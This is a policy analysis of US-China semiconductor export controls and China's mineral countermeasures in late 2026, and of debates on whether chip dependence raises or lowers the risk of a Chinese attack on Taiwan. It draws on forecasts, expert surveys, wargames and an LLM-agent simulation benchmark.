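The day after the remote-access rule of 16 November 2026, the Commerce Ministry said the rule deviated from the consensus between the two presidents. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as promising countermeasures if the United States should "insist on going its own way". The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

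Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for his third summit of the year with Xi, who met him at the airport, a rare honour. They held talks on the 19th, the day the American rule took effect. The meeting was friendly but settled little, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the American administration and so wanted to protect their relationship with Trump. Reimposing the rare earth controls would have destroyed the truce. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, said that China "need not harbor excessive illusions" about what summits could change. Zhou Enlai gave similar advice about Soviet aid in 1956.

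Beijing could easily have carried out its threat by letting the suspension of the mineral ban expire, but on 24 November it extended the suspension. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) gives the new period as 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 and lists superhard materials and looser reviews of graphite exports among the terms. The new suspension lasts two months, down from a year. The short extension let Beijing avoid a breach before the next summit while making Washington wait for each further period of supply. The separate pause on the rare earth controls of October 2025 ends on 10 January.

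Six days later Beijing announced that exports of certain advanced robots and their parts would need a licence from 29 December. The rules cover machines that can, for example, move at 20 kilometres an hour or more and work in extreme temperatures. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) says the official reason is the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and reports that Beijing had notified some foreign governments in advance. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the controls a tit-for-tat response to American limits on foreign robots in July. It also quotes Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, who sees a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese firms play a key role.

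Chinese companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, but that share gives Beijing less leverage than its share of gallium does, because factories do not yet depend on these machines and most buyers are researchers. The controls also hurt Chinese firms. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) notes that Unitree, a leading maker, earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell by 8 percent. Accepting that loss could make the controls a costly signal of resolve, although officials can limit the loss by granting licences freely. Beijing did not describe the robot controls as the countermeasure it had promised on 17 November.

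### Does Beijing now deter Washington?

The subsidiaries rule is the best evidence that China's pressure over minerals has changed US policy. Washington put the rule into effect, suspended it after China restricted rare earths, and has kept it suspended for more than a year. The pressure may also have led Trump to allow sales of the H200, but he might have allowed them anyway, since Huang was lobbying him and the US government stood to receive a share of the proceeds.

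The remote-access rule is the best evidence that China does not carry out its warnings, or at least not reliably. Washington issued the rule three days before the summit, when the presidents had most to lose from a quarrel. The rule stayed in force after China's warning, and China went on supplying minerals. American officials learned in November that a step of this size did not affect their gallium supply, which makes China's next warning less believable.

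Smaller American restrictions continued during the truce. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports a 1 December statement in which the Commerce Ministry complained that the Federal Communications Commission alone had introduced more than 20 measures against China since the Busan meeting. The ministry also objected to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and to proposed limits on American investment. China's leverage over minerals seems to have deterred only the measures that Washington thought most likely to end the truce.

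The threat also sways Trump more than Congress. He wants the truce and can be persuaded that a shortage of magnets would ruin it. The members of Congress who are writing chip controls into the defence bill would bear less of the blame for a shortage, and Beijing cannot restrain them with offers to the president. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Beijing sensed "a storm coming" before the new Congress takes office in January.

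Washington has made counter-threats. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the Trump administration has announced new 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, which fit the existing agreement, and has warned that it could double them if trade talks collapse. Beijing extended the mineral suspension even after this provocation, which suggests that each government is deterring the other from its largest measures.

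China's leverage from its mineral controls may not last. Chinese leaders built substitutes because they feared an American cut-off, and the controls give Americans the same reason to find other suppliers. On 17 November, as Beijing issued its warning, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their dependence on any single foreign supplier of critical minerals. Mines and refineries take years to open, so China can probably use rare earths as leverage throughout the coming negotiations. Trump is due to host Xi in Miami in mid-December, before any of the suspensions runs out. If Washington keeps the remote-access rule and Beijing extends the suspensions again in January, American officials will have stronger grounds for treating Beijing's threat of countermeasures as a bluff.

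## Taiwan: forecasts, scenarios and simulations

The gravest effect claimed for chip controls is that they make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. No attack has happened, so the evidence consists of forecasts, arguments about what China would gain or lose, expert surveys and games. These are only as good as the reasoning behind them, and some of the best known leave out chip supply.

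### Copeland's forecast and the four years since

Copeland's forecast, published on 23 August 2022, began with China's reaction to US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan weeks earlier. Beijing held large military exercises and fired missiles, but it aimed its trade sanctions mainly at Taiwanese farm goods and left chips alone. At the time, China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. Copeland inferred that Chinese leaders knew how badly sanctions could hurt them and were already holding back as a result.

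He thought the same dependence could have the opposite effect. To catch up with the United States, China needed chips that only Taiwan could mass-produce, so he warned that it might seize the island if it expected to lose access to them. He also cited a Chinese economist who had urged Beijing to seize Taiwan's chip plants if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

Copeland gave no probability, so how much the four years of peace since the October 2022 controls count against him depends on how strong a claim he was making. Suppose the chance of an attack would have been 1 percent a year without the controls. Four years of peace would then have had a probability of 96 percent if the controls made no difference, and 81 percent if they raised the chance to 5 percent a year. Someone who thought those two views equally likely in 2022 should now give Copeland's a probability of 46 percent.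 If his claim was that the controls raised the chance to 30 percent a year, four years of peace would have had a probability of only 24 percent, and someone who started at even odds should now give that view 20 percent.

Four years without a war are therefore strong evidence against the claim that exclusion makes war probable, but almost no evidence on whether it makes an unlikely war several times more likely. The forecast's conditions were also only partly met, since China kept buying ordinary chips from Taiwan and its companies could rent the best ones abroad until November 2026. Copeland expects a threatened state to try bargaining first, and Beijing did bargain, with some success, by restricting rare earths. These points are a defence of the forecast, but they also make it hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the cut-off was not complete enough.

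### The silicon shield

Taiwanese leaders sometimes call their chip industry a "silicon shield". They mean that China will not attack the factories, and the United States will defend them, because both economies depend on them.

McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argue that export controls have weakened China's reason for restraint. China has already lost access to TSMC's most advanced chips, so it would now lose less in a war that destroyed TSMC. Chinese factories could replace most of the simpler chips, and a larger share each year. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away," they write. They think Washington should have used China's dependence on imported chips as a deterrent for as long as possible, because the United States had plenty of other ways to compete.

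They treat this as one of four trends that make an invasion more likely. The others are the decay of the "One China" formulas that let Beijing, Taipei and Washington live with their disagreement, slower Chinese growth, and a military balance that favours China now but may not later. Taking the four together, they judge an invasion within ten years "likely", which the American military defines as a probability of 51 to 80 percent, and they put their estimate near the top of that range. They do not estimate how much of the danger comes from chips.

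McKinney and Harris also argue that the shield has become a "Silicon Magnet", because taking Taiwan's factories becomes more attractive to China if it cannot make advanced chips and the United States will not let it buy them. They propose that Taiwan show it would destroy the plants before losing them. But the head of Taiwan's intelligence service said there were no plans to disable TSMC, because China could capture the "golden hen" but would get no golden eggs from it.

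### Could China run captured factories?

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, agree with the intelligence chief. They accept Copeland's reasoning for goods such as oil, which an army can get by conquering the territory. But a leading chip plant needs lithography machines from ASML, German optics and lasers, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and one missing input would stop it. ASML and TSMC have reportedly also prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten conclude that the network of suppliers protects Taiwan more than the factories do.

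In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, McCallion (2022) had reached a similar conclusion for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy. He cited an industry study that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries. He also cited a congressional commission's warning that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. Even a plant captured intact would soon fall behind its foreign competitors without new machines.

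McKinney and Harris call it naive to assume that China could never use the plants. About a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workers had already moved to China, and Beijing could bribe or coerce others. They also doubt that other countries would keep boycotting factories they need so badly. They are probably right that China could eventually make some use of the plants, but the most advanced production lines depend so heavily on foreign parts and service that a quick recovery looks very unlikely.

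Chinese leaders' beliefs about Taiwan's chip plants matter more than engineers' views, but there is little evidence of what those leaders believe. Chen Wenling, the economist whom Copeland cited, works at a research centre under China's planning agency, and McKinney and Harris report that the government censored the remark. The censors may have thought the idea wrong, or just unwise to publish. McKinney and Harris also quote an independent analyst, Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a springboard for China's economic transformation. Two commentators are not enough to show that the leadership sees the plants as a prize.

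An invented calculation helps to separate the shield from the magnet. Let *c* be the value to China of the chips it buys from Taiwan, *W* the value of running the captured plants itself, and *q* the chance that it could run them. An attack loses *c* for certain and gains *W* with probability *q*, so as far as chips are concerned it is worth

*qW* − *c*.

If *W* is 50 and *c* was 20 before the controls, chips gave China a reason to attack only if *q* was above 0.4. If the controls reduced *c* to 12, the threshold falls to 0.24. If *q* is close to zero, as Pham and Scholten think, chips give China no reason to attack at any value of *c*, but they deter it less than before, because it would now lose 12 by attacking instead of 20. Pham and Scholten accept this, arguing that American export controls push China to replace its foreign suppliers and so reduce what it would lose.

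### A motive to stop American supply

China could also want to stop Taiwan's factories from supplying the United States, even if they never supplied China. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) bases this argument on the American lead in AI, which depends on chips that come almost entirely from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a lead they could never close, cutting off the chips would slow American progress, and taking Taiwan would also achieve an aim they have held for decades.

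China's motive to hurt American AI by acting against Taiwan would weaken as chip production moved to the United States. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, but the factory still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, so a Chinese leader who wanted to hurt American AI would do more damage by acting before then. The Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan has called a shift of that size impossible, so American AI probably remains vulnerable to action against Taiwan.

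Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

To include this motive in the calculation, let *D* be the value to China of stopping American supply, and assume captured plants would produce nothing. The chip motive is then *D* − *c*. The figures are again invented.

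| Situation | Value to China of the chips it buys from Taiwan (*c*) | Value to China of stopping American supply (*D*) | Net motive to attack (*D* − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls, with AI a minor concern | 20 | 4 | −16 |
| Controls in force, with AI seen as decisive | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| The same, once American factories meet half of American needs | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, once China also makes most of its own ordinary chips | 5 | 12 | 7 |

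Of the 28-point rise in net motive between the first two rows, 8 points come from the fall in what China buys and 20 from the greater importance of AI. If this split is roughly right, lifting the controls would not remove the danger that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, although it would also reduce *D* if the extra chips let China keep pace. Their concern holds even if captured factories would be useless, because the attacker they describe does not need the factories to work.

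One weakness in the argument is that stopping new chips would leave America with the ones it already has. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 percent and China's at about 15 percent. If American growth stopped completely and China's stock grew by 40 percent a year, China would need nearly five years to catch up. It would take longer if factories in Arizona and elsewhere kept producing, and less time if ageing American chips failed. An attack would have to keep Taiwan's factories out of action for most of that period. It would therefore be a poor way to overtake the United States quickly, though it could still appeal to a leader desperate to stop the gap from widening.

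Powers-Riggs and Bresnick qualify their argument, saying that political considerations will remain the most important and that China's weak economy and doubts about its armed forces argue against an early war. They also think Beijing may regard predictions of human-level AI as exaggerated, since it has concentrated on applying AI in industry and robotics. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote in August 2025, which gives Chinese leaders more reason to reconsider.

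### How much chips weigh beside politics

McCallion thinks chips do little to either encourage or deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He points out that a 2005 law allows China to use force if Taiwan moves to independence or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and that neither condition concerns chips. An industry study estimated that if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year, electronics companies worldwide would lose $490 billion in revenue. Researchers at RAND estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent. If Beijing would accept that loss to gain Taiwan, McCallion sees no reason to think losing some chips would stop it.

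The Council on Foreign Relations similarly judges that Taiwan's chips give China more to lose by using force but don't reduce its desire for the island. It also judges that Beijing would almost certainly attack after a formal declaration of independence, whatever the economic damage.

Public support in China for unification by force also rose before the controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have caused that rise. McKinney and Harris cite surveys in which support was 7 percent in 2013, 53 percent in nine large cities in 2019, and 55 percent in an online survey in 2020 and 2021. The surveys used different samples, so the true change may be smaller.

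The cost argument shows that chips are unlikely to settle the matter alone, but they could still add to other considerations. If Chinese leaders thought that war would leave them 200 points worse off on the table's scale, a chip motive of 12 would make no difference. If they thought war and peace were nearly equal, 12 points could decide the question or bring forward an attack they already intended to make. The chip motive is most dangerous when other restraints have already failed, as McKinney and Harris believe they have. A hopeless military outlook would still rule out force for a rival with several ways to respond to exclusion, as in the earlier choice between depending, building and fighting.

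### Keeping China dependent

If the prospect of losing chips deters China even a little, Washington might do better to keep China buying them. Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, proposes this in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter written after the October 2022 rules. He would let most chips flow to China but restrict the tools, the parts inside the tools and the engineers it needs to make its own. He calls this a "jet-engine strategy" because it withholds the means of production rather than the finished product. He compares the aim to stopping China from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, while still letting it buy oil.

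The rules of the time covered tools for logic chips at 16 nanometres and below. He would extend them to the older 28-nanometre generation, which cars, appliances and weapons use in large numbers. He would also restrict components, because Chinese toolmakers still depend on foreign suppliers. NAURA, the largest, buys power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts from American, European and Japanese firms.

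Pottinger does not think the silicon shield works today. He writes that if there is one, "Beijing does not yet fear it", and he doubts that chips will be a main factor in any decision to invade. He thinks Xi would start a war only if he were optimistic about its costs, so anything that makes a wartime shortage look worse could help dissuade him.

Pottinger, Copeland, and McKinney and Harris all want China to keep depending on imported chips. Copeland wants Beijing to feel secure about its supply, Pottinger wants it to worry about losing that supply in a war, and McKinney and Harris want it to have something to lose. They regard the October 2022 controls as a mistake, whereas Pottinger supports them. His support is in tension with his aim, because the best AI chips are among the goods whose loss would hurt China most. He argues that keeping them out of Chinese weapons and supercomputers matters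 more.

Washington has already denied China access to many AI chips, which leaves it much less to threaten to withhold. Its threat to cut off ordinary chips is also weakening, for reasons it only partly controls. Chinese factories are learning to make the simpler chips, and Beijing has limited its companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200, which reduces what Washington can threaten to take away. Selling more freely would restore the deterrent only if Beijing allowed its companies to become dependent again.

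Another difficulty with Pottinger's plan is that he argues openly for preserving China's dependence so that a cut-off would hurt, and Chinese planners can read his argument. Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion implies that a buyer who expects this treatment will spend more on substitutes. For the plan to work, the tool restrictions would have to slow Chinese factories by more than this extra spending speeds them up. They may well do so for the most advanced chips, where Pham and Scholten cite estimates that China will not have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine before 2030. They are less likely to do so for 28-nanometre chips, which China already makes in large quantities.

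Pham and Scholten would instead limit controls to technology with direct military uses, and give them expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They acknowledge that this advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thought the danger lay mostly in the next few years might prefer the largest possible technological lead now.

McCallion suggests that if the prospect of losing chips does deter Beijing, it will probably wait to attack until it can make its own. In the forecasts, China's dependence on foreign lithography and America's dependence on Taiwan end at about the same time, around 2030 or later. China would then have less to lose from an attack but less to gain by stopping American supply, so the net effect on the risk of an attack is hard to predict.

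### What experts and games have found

Surveys of specialists roughly show how likely they think a war is, but not how chip supply affects that likelihood. CSIS's *Survey Results* summarises a poll of 64 experts on China and Taiwan, most of them former American officials and intelligence analysts, conducted between 10 August and 8 September 2022. Of these experts, 63 percent thought an invasion possible within ten years, and 77 percent thought China would invade at once if Taiwan declared independence. According to McKinney and Harris, only 10 percent considered an invasion probable, which makes their own estimate an outlier. The poll ended a month before the chip controls, so it cannot show whether the controls changed the experts' views.

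In a later survey of American and Taiwanese specialists, Lin, Hart and colleagues asked what China would do if it wanted to force unification within five years. The most common answer was a blockade with heavy use of military force, which 80 percent thought likely. A blockade could halt chip exports without a landing, so the finding bears on the motive to stop American supply. Only 13 percent of the Americans and 6 percent of the Taiwanese thought China's 2027 military goals would affect its decision, which weakens the case for treating 2027 as a deadline. The full report, CSIS's *Surveying the Experts*, has headings on Taiwan's 2024 election and a Chinese economic slowdown, but none on chips.

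The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) built a game in which teams playing the United States, China and Taiwan dealt with a worldwide shortage of leading-edge chips. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the China team offered incentives to foreign engineers, kept up restrictions on Taiwanese farm exports and tourism, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to gain preferential access. It used military power only alongside other tools or to distract from its long-term strategy.

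The game is mild evidence against the idea that a shortage leads straight to force, but its players still had a peaceful way to get chips. They played before the October 2022 controls, when a Chinese buyer could hope to gain better access by investing. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) objected, as its title indicates, to giving chips such a central place. Collins and Erickson's *Silicon Hegemon* (2023) considered the possibility of a takeover without a war.

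Other exercises begin after China has decided to act. CSIS played a Chinese blockade 26 times, and in CSIS's *Report Launch* the presenters supposed that Xi had chosen to challenge the status quo "for whatever reason". The games could therefore show how a blockade might unfold, but not whether fear of losing chips would cause one. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives found no good short-term response to the loss of Taiwanese chips. The researchers said that the exercise produced no definitive results.

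Scenario planning is even further from a forecast, because it helps planners prepare for different futures without giving a probability for any of them. Magistad describes an exercise in which more than two dozen experts at the Hoover Institution listed over 200 forces that could shape the next decade, and a smaller group cut them to 40 and then to two.

Organisers of a game could test the claim about expectations more directly by running the same crisis many times. They would tell half of the China teams that chip supply would probably continue and the other half that it would probably end, but give both the same supply at the start. Any difference in how often the two groups chose force would show how expectations affected the players, though China's leaders might respond differently.

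### AI agents and the 2022 controls

AI models can play such roles many times at little cost. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of policies, simulated the October 2022 controls with 13 AI agents, each representing one party, such as the Chinese government, American chipmakers, TSMC or Taiwan. The researchers gave each agent a record of that party's past conduct, a list of its aims and red lines, and some published forecasts about AI. The agents ran on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

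The agents debated for ten rounds and hardly changed their positions. DeepSeek's agents changed position in 1 of 370 opportunities and Qwen's in 13 of 390. The agents playing the American government supported wider controls, and those playing companies on both sides supported looser ones. The agent playing the Chinese government supported keeping the controls as they were, because it could use them to justify self-reliance. Taiwan's agent also supported keeping them, to preserve the importance of the island's factories.

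In another version, the agents could propose joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. American and allied agents planned factories and supply agreements, while Chinese agents set up national chip funds. When the researchers instructed every agent to include a partner from the rival side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides. The resulting deals allowed trade in weaker chips under mutual inspection and offered market access in return for an end to retaliation, but they left out the most advanced chips.

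The simulated Chinese government resembles the real one, which has used American restrictions to justify its own industrial programme. The resemblance is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders intended, because both models finished training around 2024 and their training data probably covered the controls and China's response. Le and colleagues limited the written records to information from before October 2022, but they could not remove what the models had learned in training. In their test, an older model, GPT-3.5, reproduced four of six facts from 2023 or later, although its training data supposedly ended in September 2021.

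The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Le and colleagues say that the contrast between no cross-border coalitions and 37 came from the instruction, not from the agents' behaviour. The agents' records came from public documents, which leave out private deliberations of the kind recorded in Japan in 1941. An agent that repeats Beijing's official reasons for self-reliance therefore cannot show whether China's leaders believe them.

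Le and colleagues also tested how well these models predict what real parties do. For each of 2,466 pairs of a policy and an affected party, the models had to predict which of 15 kinds of action, if any, the party would take. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and models lost marks for missing real actions and for predicting ones that never happened. Neither model scored above 0.25, even when given the party's past conduct. Predicting that every party would comply scored 0.12.

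The list of actions includes building, lobbying and restricting, but not the use of force. In the chip simulation, the researchers also did not vary how much future supply the Chinese agents expected, so the results don't show whether losing hope of getting American chips would make China more likely to attack Taiwan.
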